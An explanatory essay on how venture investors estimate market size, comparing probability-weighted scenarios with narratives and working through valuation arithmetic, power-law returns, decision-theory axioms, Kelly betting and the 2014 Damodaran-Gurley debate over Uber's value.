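# Expected value and stories in investment decisions: why market size is hard to estimate

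## Market size, scenarios and stories

Venture capital investors buy shares in young private companies and hope to sell them years later for far more. Most of these companies have little or no revenue when investors buy in, so the decision depends largely on a guess about how big their markets will become. Investors make that guess in two different ways, and a single pitch can illustrate both.

A founder asks an investor to fund a device that lets households sell electricity from a parked electric car back to the grid. Nobody buys such a device today. The investor could begin with three scenarios for the next ten years. In the first, electric cars remain a minority, power companies keep households out of the electricity market, and total sales of the device are $200 million a year. In the second, electric cars become common but only some regions let households sell power, and sales are $2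 billion a year. In the third, electric cars become common, almost every region lets households sell power, and sales are $20 billion a year. She gives these scenarios probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Multiplying each market size by its probability and adding the results gives an expected market of $0.12 billion + $0.6 billion + $2 billion = $2.72 billion a year.

Or the investor may decide without estimating any numbers. She has believed for years that homes will become small power stations and that the big utilities will shrink as the landline phone companies did. The device fits that future, and within ten minutes she wants to invest. A colleague who thinks that utilities always win their fights with regulators hears the same pitch and turns it down just as fast, also without estimating any numbers.

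The $2.72 billion is an *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Market size* means the yearly revenue that all sellers of a product could earn together. Companies call its upper limit the total addressable market, or TAM, in their prospectuses. A *scenario* describes one way the future could go and the market size that would follow. The scenarios in the example differ because of *trends*, which are large changes in technology, law, prices or habits that affect many businesses at once, such as the spread of electric cars.

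The arithmetic is easy once the investor has her three probabilities, but those depend on her *priors*. A prior is the probability a person gives to something before looking at the evidence on the case. The investor had a view of electric cars and of regulators before she met the founder, and the founder's prototype gives her little evidence about either. A *story*, or *narrative*, is an account of how the future will unfold and why, held without explicit probabilities. Someone who decides by a story is often treating one future as nearly certain, perhaps without realizing it.

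### How an early-stage investor earns money

Venture investors mostly invest through funds, which pool money from pension funds, endowments and other large investors. A fund typically lasts about ten years, according to Mauboussin and Callahan's *Public to Private Equity in the United States* (2026). Its managers spend roughly the first five years buying stakes and the next five selling them and returning the money to investors. The investor who leads an early funding round can often secure about 20% of the company, according to *Chasing Outliers*, an article from the investment firm iCapital.

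Suppose the investor pays $2 million for 20% of the car-battery company, which values the whole company at $10 million. Later investors buy newly issued shares, which shrinks her stake to, say, 10%. Eight years on, a larger firm buys the company for $500 million and she receives $50 million, 25 times what she put in. Investors call this ratio the multiple and write it 25x. Before the sale, the company will normally have paid her nothing.

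The sale, which investors call the exit, happens when another company buys the start-up or when the start-up lists its shares on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO). Exits take years. In *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions*, Kyle Stanford (2026), an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, looked at unicorns, start-ups worth $1 billion or more, that had exited in the past decade. Those in the San Francisco Bay Area took 7.7 years from their first venture funding to exit, and those in New York took 6.1. NVCA, the US venture industry's trade association, counted just 18 companies that went public in the third quarter of 2026, while 992 unicorns with a combined valuation of $5.7 trillion remained private.

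An investor who buys in 2026 is therefore paying for a share of a sale price some time in the 2030s. With an established company, she could start from its profits and estimate how fast they will grow. A company without revenue has no such record, so she has to estimate its future revenue from the size of the market and the share of it that the company wins. The size of the market limits that revenue, and a bad market is harder to fix than a low share. Founders can change a start-up's team and product but not its market, as Gupta points out in *Market Sizing*, a set of slides for researchers at Boston University.

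The venture firm Pillar VC, whose advice to founders Gupta reprints, works out how large a startup's market must be from the price the company could sell for. Yearly revenue of $100–250 million is enough to make a company worth $1 billion, and a leader in its category often holds 10–20% of its market. Founders who want venture money should therefore aim at a target market of $1–3 billion. Many sound businesses have smaller markets. If 10,000 people a year buy a $1,000 product, the market is $10 million, and Gupta allows that a fifth of it may be enough to start a business. A venture fund would still decline, because even capturing the whole market could not lead to the large sale that funds depend on.

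### Two ways of sizing a market

Investors and founders estimate market size either by narrowing down an industry total or by building up from customers and prices. In *Diligence on Market Size*, part of a handbook for people who invest their own money in start-ups, Wallin and Baltaxe explain both methods with an imaginary $10 tyre-pressure sensor for 19-inch wheels. They stress that the market for it is the value of the sensors sold. Founders commonly quote the value of the industry they sell into instead, which here would be cars or wheels.

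*Top-down* sizing starts with a published total for the product, or for the closest match, and narrows it. To use invented numbers, suppose a research company reports that tyre-pressure sensors bring in $3 billion a year worldwide, and that a fifth of them go on 19-inch wheels. The market is then $600 million a year. *Bottom-up* sizing starts with the potential buyers. Suppose carmakers sell 5 million cars a year with 19-inch wheels. If each car needs four sensors at $10 each, the market is $200 million a year.

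A gap that large usually has a cause worth finding. If the published total counts factory-fitted sensors at $30 each, $600 million is 20 million sensors, the same number as in the bottom-up estimate, and the start-up's lower price explains the whole difference. The bottom-up method also raises questions that are easy to miss in an industry total. Wallin and Baltaxe ask whether the sensor is for new cars or cars already on the road, and whether it appeals mainly to drivers who care about price, such as Ford buyers rather than BMW buyers. If only half of the buyers care about price, the $200 million estimate falls to $100 million.

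Gupta's bottom-up method multiplies price by quantity, and he illustrates it with a real case that has a source for nearly every step. The United States had 313 million people in 2012. About 0.512% of them develop cancer in a year, which makes 1.6 million patients. In 39.4% of those patients, or 628,420 people, the cancer has spread to nearby or distant parts of the body. Imaging for each costs an average of $1,285 a year, so the market for diagnosing and monitoring such cancers is about $805 million. A sceptical investor can dispute each figure separately, such as the imaging prices, which date from 2008. That isn't possible when the founder of a hotel-software company says that global tourism is worth $8 trillion and that 1% of it would be plenty, which is Pillar VC's example of how to lose an investor's trust.

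Many pitches show three nested figures: the TAM, the part of it the company can serve, and the part it can realistically win. In Gupta's example of the ride-hailing company Uber, these are the value of all taxi and ride-hailing services in the world, the value of those in the cities where Uber operates, and the share of that second figure Uber can capture. The labels are less exact than they look, and Gupta challenges the reader to find three people who calculate the figures in the same way.

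Both methods also start from what people buy now, while the investor's return depends on what they will buy when she sells. Over seven or eight years, the number of customers and the price can both change a lot. A scenario is in effect a bottom-up estimate for a later date. If the car-battery device sells for $500, the three scenarios imply 400,000, 4 million and 40 million buyers a year, and the investor cannot tell which is closest by counting today's electric cars.

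Gupta tells founders to present a market as a story that begins with one person who urgently needs the product and moves on to the groups who would buy it next. This is a narrower use of "story", since it concerns customers and may not cover the wider future. Such a story also suits an investor of the second kind very well, because she can place these customers in the future she already expects.

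### How unequal the returns are

Venture investors long said that a third of their investments lose everything, a third return the money or a little more, and a third earn the profit. The investor Seth Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, compared this rule with data on more than 21,000 financings and found that it did not hold. Recent figures are even further from it. The first two columns below give Stanford's results for investments in Bay Area companies at the seed stage, the earliest in the data.

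| Multiple | Share of investments | Multiple assumed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1x | 85.2% | 0.19x | 0.16 |
| 1–5x | 6.8% | 3x | 0.20 |
| 5–10x | 3.4% | 7.5x | 0.26 |
| 10–20x | 2.3% | 15x | 0.35 |
| 20–50x | 1.4% | 35x | 0.49 |
| 50x or more | 0.9% | 100x | 0.90 |

The other two columns give a rough calculation of the average, using the middle of each bracket except the first and last. For the losers, 0.19x reflects an average loss of 81% among losing investments on the platform AngelList, a figure from *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023). The 100x in the last row is a guess. On these assumptions a dollar returns $2.36 on average, although 85 investments in 100 lose money. The last row covers nine investments in a thousand but supplies 38% of the average. Changing the guess to 50x lowers the average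 to 1.9x, and changing it to 200x raises the average to 3.3x, but the typical investment still loses money.

Stanford counts only investments that have ended. Failures tend to end sooner than successes, so the table probably overstates the share of losers somewhat, and other data put it lower. *VC by the Numbers*, a series of posts by the investment firm Correlation Ventures, covers all stages of funding. In the decade to mid-2023, nearly half of the financings and 37% of the dollars invested lost money. The sources agree more closely on the share of very large returns. Correlation Ventures found that less than 4% of the dollars returned 10x or more, and Stanford (2025), in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, found that under 5% of investments returned 20x or more. Correlation Ventures also found that, since the early 1990s, 5% of the capital has generated 63%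 of the industry's profits, and 20% has generated about 90%.

Exit value was even more concentrated in the first half of 2026. The sales of the AI company xAI and the security company Wiz made up 81.2% of US venture exit value in the first quarter, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). In June, PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) grouped the IPO of the rocket company SpaceX, at $1.7 trillion, with the listings that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing. Those three exits would be worth more than all US venture-backed exits since 2000 combined.

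This shape follows a power law, in which the chance of a return larger than x shrinks in proportion to a fixed power of x. In *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy*, a power law with exponent 2.05 and a minimum return of 0.35x fits the published data on early-stage investments reasonably well. The chance of a return above a multiple x is then (0.35/x)^1.05, so about 3% of investments return more than 10x and about 0.26% return more than 100x. The median return, which half of the investments beat, is 0.35 × 2^(1/1.05), or 0.68x. The mean is 0.35 × 1.05/0.05, or 7.35x, more than ten times the median.

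That mean is too high, because the formula allows unlimited returns, while the largest in the past two decades have run from 50x to 1,000x. Capping returns at 1,000x lowers the mean to 2.6x, and capping them at 50x lowers it to 1.9x. Either cap leaves the median at 0.68x, which is also too high because most losing investments return nothing. So the average depends heavily on the rarest outcomes, which have the fewest past cases to measure.

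*Sustainable Venture Capital* (2022) describes the mean of a power law as "meaningless in most cases" because most observations lie far below it. The mean is a poor guide to the typical start-up, but it is meaningful for an investor who holds many, as a simulation by Correlation Ventures shows. The firm drew tens of thousands of random portfolios of 1 to 100 companies from its records. The average return was the same at every size, but the median return rose with portfolio size and nearly matched the average at 100 companies. Portfolios of eight companies lost money 28% of the time, compared with 6% for portfolios of 100.

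Real funds' returns still vary widely. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*, which draws on funds that use Carta's software, reports that the median fund from 2017 has a total value of 1.89 times the money its investors paid in, counting stakes it has yet to sell. At the 90th percentile, the figure is 4.08 times.

The car-battery pitch is lopsided in the same way before anyone invests. Nearly three-quarters of its $2.72 billion expected market comes from a scenario with a 10% chance, and there is a 90% chance that the market will be smaller than that average.

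## The case for averaging market sizes by probability

An investor who prices a company on the probability-weighted average of her market-size scenarios is using a market size she does not expect to see. The reason to do this is easiest to follow in a full valuation, from market size to company price.

For outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, which must add up to 1, the expected value is

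p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ.

Suppose the founder of the car-battery company persuades the investor that the device would also work with home batteries, which raises the largest market from $20 billion to $30 billion a year. There is still a 60% chance of a $0.2 billion market, a 30% chance of a $2 billion market and a 10% chance of the largest market. The expected market is now $0.12 billion + $0.6 billion + $3 billion = $3.72 billion, and 81% of it comes from the least likely scenario.

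To turn a market size into a price, she needs more assumptions. If the company succeeds, it takes 10% of the market, keeps 20% of its revenue as profit and sells for 20 times its yearly profit. That makes it worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.4 times the yearly market. She gives it a 5% chance of succeeding and assumes that she otherwise loses her whole investment. She then discounts the result at 15% a year. At that rate $1 grows to $4.05 in ten years, so $1 due in ten years is worth about 25 cents today.

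| Market in ten years | Probability | Company's value if it succeeds | Contribution after the 5% chance | Contribution in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | 60% | $80 million | $2.4 million | $0.6 million |
| $2 billion | 30% | $800 million | $12 million | $3.0 million |
| $30 billion | 10% | $12 billion | $60 million | $14.8 million |
| Total | 100% | | $74.4 million | $18.4 million |

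The company is worth about $18.4 million today. If the founder's price values it at $15 million, the investor should accept, assuming no later share sales shrink her stake. If she had used only the most likely market size, $0.2 billion, she would have valued the company at about $1 million and turned the founder down.

The average gives the better answer. If she buys 200 companies like this one, each with its own market and its own chance of success, for a total of $3 billion, then on average 190 of them fail, six sell for $80 million each, three for $800 million each and one for $12 billion. She receives $14.88 billion, almost five times what she paid. An investor who goes by the most likely case turns down all 200. The expected total for any group of investments is the sum of their expected values. Neither the most likely value nor the median has this property, so an investor who uses them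 cannot work out what her whole portfolio should earn.

The most likely scenario also depends on how she divides up the future. She could split the $0.2 billion scenario into markets of $0.1 billion, $0.2 billion and $0.3 billion, each with a 20% chance. Her beliefs have barely changed, but the most likely scenario is now the $2 billion market, and a valuation based on it is ten times higher. The average is still $3.72 billion.

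Averaging the market sizes first is a shortcut that works only if the company's chance of success, market share and profit margin are the same in every scenario. They may differ, because a $30 billion market would attract large competitors. If that lowered the chance of success there from 5% to 2%, the company would be worth $9.5 million today and the price would be too high. When these factors differ, the investor has to value the company in each scenario and average those values.

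Valuation guides recommend a similar procedure. McKinsey's *Valuing high-tech companies* advises starting with the potential size of the market and the company's share of it, then valuing the company under several scenarios weighted by probability. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a version called the First Chicago Approach, in which, for example, a 2% chance that a start-up is worth $150 million adds $3 million to its value.

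### Counting failure once

The 15% rate compensates the investor for waiting and for risks that she cannot avoid by owning many companies, such as a recession that hurts nearly all of them at once. It should not also compensate her for the chance that this company fails, because the 5% already accounts for that.

Many venture investors instead account for failure in the discount rate, valuing the company as if it will succeed and then discounting at a very high rate. Aswath Damodaran, in *Valuing and Pricing Young and Start-up Firms*, slides from New York University, lists typical target rates of 50–70% a year for start-ups and 40–60% for companies at the next stage. In the example, a successful company is worth $1.488 billion on average over the three markets. Discounting that at 55.2% a year for ten years gives $18.4 million, the same value as a 5% chance of success and a 15% discount rate.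 So a target rate in the usual range can stand in for a 95% chance of failure. Using both the high rate and the 5% chance counts the risk of failure twice. Five per cent of $1.488 billion, discounted at 55.2%, is only $0.9 million, so the investor would refuse a company that she should buy.

Executives in large firms similarly raise a risky project's discount rate because they worry that it will fail, according to McKinsey's *Avoiding a risk premium that unnecessarily kills your project*.

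Even when an investor uses a high discount rate on its own, it makes the chance of failure depend on how long the investment lasts. A 55.2% rate amounts to a 15% rate plus a 26% chance of failure every year. If the company could be sold in five years instead of ten, the same rate would imply that its chance of success had risen from 5% to 22%, although the investor may have no reason to think so. Damodaran (2016), in *The D(discount) rate is a receptacle for your hopes and fears*, recommends a separate probability of failure for start-ups, for young biotech companies that may not win approval for a drug, and for banks whose shareholders may be wiped out. He argues that a discount rate suits the risk that a continuing business's earnings will rise and fall, but not the risk that the business will end.

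In his own valuation of Zomato, an Indian food-delivery company, he kept the two separate. He assumed that the market would reach $25 billion in a decade and that Zomato would have 40% of it. He discounted its cash flows at 10.25% a year in the early years and separately allowed for a 10% chance that the company would fail.

The opposite error is to leave risk out of the discount rate. Damodaran warns that taking an expected value across scenarios does not adjust for risk. A guaranteed $74.4 million in ten years has the same expected value as the car-battery company, but most people would pay more for the guarantee.

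### Investments that usually lose

Averaging market sizes by probability often favors investments that will probably lose money. Mauboussin and Callahan (2025) defend this in *Probabilities and Payoffs* with the example of an imaginary drug.

| How the drug does | Payoff | Probability | Payoff × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | $2.5 million | 10% | $250,000 |
| Better than average | $1.2 million | 20% | $240,000 |
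| Average | $137,500 | 40% | $55,000 |
| Worse than average | $20,000 | 20% | $4,000 |
| Very poorly | $10,000 | 10% | $1,000 |

The expected value is $550,000, which is four times the payoff in the most likely scenario. The two best scenarios account for 89% of it. A buyer who pays $400,000 for the drug has a 70% chance of losing money, but the purchase is still good because the expected value is higher than the price.

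An investor's results depend on how much she makes when she is right and loses when she is wrong, as well as on how often she is right. Mauboussin and Callahan call this the Babe Ruth effect. When the baseball player Babe Ruth retired, he had struck out more often than anyone in major league history, yet his record slugging percentage, a measure of hitting power, has never been beaten. Mauboussin and Callahan compare about 34,000 five-year returns on large US public stocks with more than 31,000 venture deals. They found that 25% of the stock investments lost money, compared with 62% of the venture deals, and that more than half of the venture deals lost at least half of what investors had put in. Venture funds as a group have still earned more than public stocks, but in bursts, with long stretches in which they did no better or only slightly better.

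The two writers also want investors to state probabilities as numbers. They surveyed more than 3,000 people about what probabilities they attach to common phrases, and even without the most extreme answers at either end, "might happen" meant anything from 10% to 70%. Two partners in a venture firm could agree that large power markets "might happen" and have very different valuations in mind. Numbers also make mistakes harder to explain away later, because anyone can check them against what happened.

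To set the numbers, Mauboussin and Callahan suggest starting with the record of a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and adjusting as evidence comes in. They prefer about five scenarios to the usual three because people tend to consider too narrow a range of outcomes. They distinguish investing from rolling dice because most of an investor's probabilities are personal judgements, and some deserve much more confidence than others.

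Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, takes the argument further. *Black Swan Farming* (Graham, 2012) reports that the companies Y Combinator had funded were worth about $10 billion in total, and that Dropbox and Airbnb made up about three-quarters of that. Graham concluded that only a start-up's chance of becoming enormous matters to an investor's returns, not its chance of succeeding.

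A company that will probably fail can be worth more than one that will probably succeed. A sensible software business with a 60% chance of selling for $40 million in ten years, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected sale value of $24 million, or $5.9 million today. The car-battery company is one-twelfth as likely to succeed but is worth three times as much.

Graham finds this hard to act on. He struggles to turn down founders who seem likely to do well, even when 19-year-olds with no fixed idea may have a better chance of building something huge. The best ideas also tend to look bad at first, because someone would already have pursued an obviously good one. Facebook, for example, struck him as a way for college students to waste time. He doubts that Y Combinator takes enough risk. In the last group for which he calculated the figure, 94% of the companies that tried to raise more money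 after the programme succeeded. He thinks the right share might be nearer 30%, but admits he could not tolerate a rate that low.

Graham's argument depends on how large the wins are. He supposes that a big winner returns 10,000 times the investment, so an investor could back a thousand complete failures for each winner and still end up with ten times her money. At 1,000 times, about the most that any recent venture investment has returned, the same thousand failures would leave her with roughly what she started with, after years of waiting. A firm like Y Combinator, which buys in very early at low prices, can hope for larger multiples than most. The argument also doesn't help much in choosing between unlikely companies, since, as Graham notes, the vast majority of ideas that seem bad are bad.

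### What the theorems prove

These arguments all rely on what happens over many investments. Decision theorists have another defence of averaging that applies even to a single choice. It comes from two theorems and concerns averages of *utility*, which measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome and need not rise in proportion to money.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the earlier theorem in 1944. It deals with lotteries, meaning options whose prizes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the four conditions, or axioms, that they placed on a person's preferences:

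- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers C to B and B to A, she prefers C to A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she likes a given chance of B at least as much as the same chance of A, provided that she gets the same thing otherwise.

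Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person meets all four conditions if and only if there is some way of assigning a utility to every prize so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

These conditions rule out choosing by the most likely outcome alone. Someone who chooses that way prefers $2 million to $1 million, but has no preference between a 40% chance of $2 million and a 40% chance of $1 million, because the most likely result of both is nothing. No assignment of utilities can produce that pattern, so she must break at least one of the conditions.

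The theorem allows an investor to be as cautious as she likes, as long as her choices are consistent, so she need not go by the average in dollars. Suppose she gives a utility of 0 to getting nothing and 1 to getting $10 million. If a certain $1 million is as good to her as a 60% chance of $10 million, then $1 million has a utility of 0.6. A 10% chance of $10 million has a utility of only 0.1, so she should take the certain $1 million, although both options are worth $1 million on average.

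An investor never knows the probabilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed she would. The statistician Leonard Savage removed that assumption in 1954. He started from a person's preferences between actions whose results depend on how the world turns out. If she would rather win a prize when a coin lands heads than win the same prize when it lands tails, she must think heads more likely. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy six axioms, they fix a single set of probabilities for her, together with utilities, and she chooses as if she were maximizing her average utility under those probabilities. In principle, then, we could work out from her bets the probability she gives to a $30 billion market, even if she had never put a number on it.

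The probabilities in Savage's theorem are the investor's own, and nothing in the proof makes them accurate. One investor can give the $30 billion market a 10% probability and another can give it 1%, and both can satisfy every axiom. They will value the company very differently, and the theorem provides no way to choose between them.

People also disagree about whether rational preferences must obey the axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais found a famous case against independence, which Mauboussin and Callahan describe. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance shared by both options, which pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.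 Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too. Many people keep their answers after hearing this, and some philosophers think they are right to, because getting nothing is worse when one has given up a sure million.

Savage's proof also requires a person to have preferences among impossible actions, such as one that brings everyone total bliss even in worlds where a meteor has killed everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* adds that a person whose choices fit the formula need not have the probabilities in it, since other descriptions of her may fit the same choices. The theorems give an investor a reason to be consistent, but they don't establish how big the market will be or how much caution is reasonable.

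### One bet or many

Jason Cohen, a software entrepreneur, advises people making one large commitment not to use expected value at all. In *Deciding whether an investment is worthwhile*, a post on his site Smart Bear, he compares two opportunities that each take a year and $50,000. One pays a guaranteed $1 million. The other has a 10% chance of paying $10 million and otherwise pays nothing. Both have an expected payoff of $1 million, or 20 times the cost, but the risky one has a 90% chance of wasting the year and the money. He finds it absurd to call that a 20x investment. His advice is for people choosing a job or putting their savings into a start-up, who can do this only once or twice.

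Cohen has a good point about dollars, and economists have accepted it since 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli argued that an extra coin is worth less to someone who already has more. His example was a ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has a 50% chance of paying 20,000. If utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, as Bernoulli proposed, the ticket is worth buying only for someone with more than 49,500 ducats.

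The same formula applies to Cohen's two opportunities. To someone with $200,000, the guaranteed one is worth $950,000 after the cost, and the risky one is worth about as much as a certain gain of $29,000. To someone with $100 million, the risky one is worth about $908,000, nearly as much as the guaranteed one. So averaging by probability still works if the investor averages utilities, and for a rich investor making a small investment, averaging dollars gives nearly the same result.

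How much an investor bets matters as much as which bet she chooses. Mauboussin and Callahan borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a coin toss raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Each toss has an expected gain of 5%, so 100 people who each toss once gain about 5% as a group. But a person who keeps betting all her money will usually lose almost all of it, because one head and one tail turn $100 into $90. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, her $100 has shrunk to 52 cents. If she bets only a quarter of her money each time, the same 50 heads turn it into about $186.

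The rule for choosing that fraction comes from another physicist, John Kelly. For a simple bet, the best share of one's money to stake is the expected gain per dollar divided by the amount won per dollar. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money has an expected gain of 20 cents per dollar, so the best stake is 20%. This isn't obvious even to people with some training. The investors Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 finance students and young professionals $25 each and let them bet on such a coin. About a third lost money, including 28% of the group who lost everything.

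If the car-battery company succeeds, the three markets would pay 1.3, 13 and 198 times her stake, in today's money at the 15% rate. By Kelly's method, the best stake is about 0.15% of her wealth if the rest of her money also grows at 15%. At that fraction, buying a fifth of the company for $3 million would suit someone with $2 billion. If she had replaced the three scenarios with their average, so that success always paid 24.5 times her stake, the best stake would have come out at almost 1%. So the average market is enough to decide whether the price is fair, but she needs the separate scenarios to decide how much to invest. She should also stake less than the formula gives, because it assumes the probabilities are known and hers are guesses.

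Cohen accepts expected value for someone with many unrelated bets, such as a venture investor with 20 companies. The law of large numbers supports this, because the average result of many independent bets of the same kind almost certainly comes close to the expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many important choices, such as a career, come up too few times for the law to help.

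Even 20 companies are too few when the value is as lopsided as it is here. Suppose a fund buys a fifth of each of 50 such companies for $3 million apiece. Fifty is at the upper end of the portfolio sizes that Mauboussin and Callahan report for venture funds. The fund's expected return is five times its money, but it has only a 22% chance of owning a company that reaches $12 billion and a 36% chance of losing money overall. It would need about 600 companies for a 95% chance of at least one $12 billion sale. Real venture portfolios are less extreme. A portfolio of 100 companies like the car-battery company would lose money about a third of the time, compared with 6% for portfolios of that size in Correlation Ventures' simulation.

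Pension funds and endowments can get closer to the average than a single fund manager can, because they can spread their money over dozens of funds and thousands of companies. This works only if the companies succeed or fail independently. Fifty start-ups that all need households to be able to sell power to the grid will tend to succeed or fail together, so investing in all of them does little to spread the risk.

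## How beliefs about large trends enter the estimate

The investor had her probabilities for the car-battery market before she met the founder. Writing the expected market as a sum over possible worlds shows where they enter. Let M be the market size in ten years, and let w₁ to wₙ be the worlds, each one a way those years could go. Then

E[M] = P(w₁) × E[M | w₁] + … + P(wₙ) × E[M | wₙ],

where P(w) is the probability of a world and E[M | w] is the average market size if that world comes about. The three scenarios in the car-battery example are three such worlds.

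The investor can research the market within each world by counting cars, asking drivers what they would pay and studying rival products. The founder's point about home batteries concerned the market within one world. It raised the largest market from $20 billion to $30 billion but did not change its 10% probability. That 10% is the chance that electric cars become common and that regulators almost everywhere let households sell power. It is a prior about a trend, and she would learn nothing about it from studying the company's accounts or prototype.

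Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains why. It multiplies the odds on a world by how likely the evidence was in that world relative to the others. A working prototype is about as likely whether regulators turn out friendly or hostile, so this ratio is about 1 and the probability stays at about 10%. Some facts about a company, however, are evidence about the trend, especially early sales. If strong sales in the first region to open its market are twice as likely in the largest-market world as in the other two, seeing them raises the odds on that world from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. The company's value then rises from $18.4 million to about $30 million. But few companies at this stage have any sales.

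### How far a few percentage points move the value

The table below moves probability between the smallest and largest markets. The probability of the $2 billion market stays at 30%, and no other assumption about the company changes.

| Chance of $0.2 billion | Chance of $30 billion | Expected market | Company's value today | At a price of $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 1% | $1.04 billion | $5 million | Decline |
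| 65% | 5% | $2.23 billion | $11 million | Decline |
| 60% | 10% | $3.72 billion | $18 million | Accept |
| 50% | 20% | $6.70 billion | $33 million | Accept |

Each percentage point of probability given to the largest market adds about $1.5 million to the company's expected value, and the company is worth its price only if that probability is at least 7.7%. An investor who puts it at 5% should decline and one who puts it at 10% should buy, even if they agree about the founder, the product and the price, and both call the largest market unlikely. A phrase like "might happen" is too vague to distinguish their estimates.

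Ordinary disagreements can produce these gaps because their effects multiply. The investor's probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% imply a 40% chance that electric cars become common and, if they do, a 25% chance that nearly every region opens its market. A colleague who puts those chances at 50% and 40% doesn't sound much more optimistic, but his probability for the largest market is 20% and his valuation is $33 million.

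Research on the company can still change the decision by changing the investor's 5% estimate of its chance of success. If she gives the largest market a 5% probability, she would need to raise that estimate to 6.8% to justify paying $15 million. Weeks of research on the team and product might support that increase, but a slightly more pessimistic view of regulators would cancel it out.

### Which market to count: Uber in 2014

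In June 2014, investors put $1.2 billion into Uber at a valuation of $17 billion. Damodaran (2014), in *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches*, valued the company at $5.9 billion. He defined Uber's market as the world's taxis and limousines. Estimates for Tokyo, Britain and the United States came to about $50 billion a year, and he judged that the rest of the world spent another $50 billion. He assumed that the total would grow by 6% a year and that in ten years Uber would have 10% of it, keep 20% of the fares and turn 40% of that into operating profit. He calculated that a value of $17 billion would require a market about three times as large, or a market share at least twice as large.

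Gurley (2014), in *How to Miss By a Mile*, answered a month later that the market could be $450 billion to $1.3 trillion. Bill Gurley was an early Uber investor and board member, and he acknowledged that this might bias him. He expected better and cheaper cars for hire to bring in three to six times what taxis had, or $300–600 billion a year. He then added part of the $6 trillion a year that people spend on owning cars, based on about a billion cars at $6,000 each. If services like Uber replaced 2.5% to 12.5% of that spending, they would gain another $150–750 billion.

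Gurley argued that Uber's opportunity could therefore be 25 times the $10 billion in yearly fares that Damodaran's starting figures allowed. To reach that, Uber would need 56% of the market in Gurley's most cautious case and about 20% in the case he thought more likely. He could also point to early sales in San Francisco. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had said that the city spent about $120 million a year on taxis and limousines when the company started, and that Uber's business there was already several times larger.

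Damodaran then ran a version of this story through his own spreadsheet. With a $300 billion market growing by 3% a year and a 40% share for Uber, he valued the company at $53.4 billion, nine times his original estimate (*The Uber Phenomenon*, slides). Damodaran (2014) explained the gap in *Possible, Plausible and Probable* by saying that he and Gurley drew the lines between those three words differently. He conceded that Gurley knew far more about Uber, but kept his own valuation because insiders find it hard not to believe the best of their company and because he had often seen plausible things fail to happen.

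Neither Damodaran nor Gurley gave his story a probability, but their two valuations give a break-even probability. If their stories were the only two possibilities, $17 billion would have been a fair price for an investor who gave Gurley's about a 23% chance, so someone who thought Damodaran's was three times as likely could still have bought.

That December, Damodaran (2014), in *Up Up and Away*, let readers value Uber by choosing from a menu of assumptions. Its market could be urban car services ($100 billion), all car services including rentals ($150 billion), those plus moving and local delivery ($205 billion), or all of these plus mass transit and car sharing ($285 billion). Readers could also choose a market growth rate between 3% and 10.39% a year. Depending on those two choices alone, the total market in ten years ranged from $134 billion to $766 billion, before any assumption about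 Uber's share. Across a selection of plausible combinations, the company's value ranged from $799 million to $90.5 billion. Damodaran concluded that large differences in value almost always come from different stories about the company rather than from disagreement over one input.

### Inputs that move together

Gurley's main complaint was that Damodaran had estimated the market's size from past data while the price and the service were both changing. When more people use Uber in a city, drivers spend less time waiting, so Uber can cut fares without reducing drivers' hourly earnings. Lower fares attract more riders, and more riders attract more drivers. Pick-up times then fall, which attracts still more riders. Gurley compared the mistake to McKinsey's 1980 forecast for AT&T, which predicted 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in the United States by 2000, when there were actually 109 million.

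An investor who multiplies average inputs misses any link between them. Suppose regulators are equally likely to open the car-battery market to 10 million or 100 million drivers a year, and either 2% or 20% of those drivers, also with equal chances, will buy a $500 device. The averages are 55 million drivers and 11%, which gives 6.05 million devices, or about $3 billion a year. This estimate is correct if access and adoption are unrelated. But regulators who open the market to more drivers may also make the device pay for itself, so a larger share of drivers buy it. If high access always comes with high adoption, sales are equally likely to be 0.2 million or 20 million devices. The average is then 10.1 million devices, or about $5 billion a year.

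Price usually falls as volume rises, which brings the estimate back down. If making 20 million devices a year halves the price to $250, the average market is $2.55 billion, slightly less than the first estimate. So a founder's best case that combines the most buyers with today's price is probably impossible.

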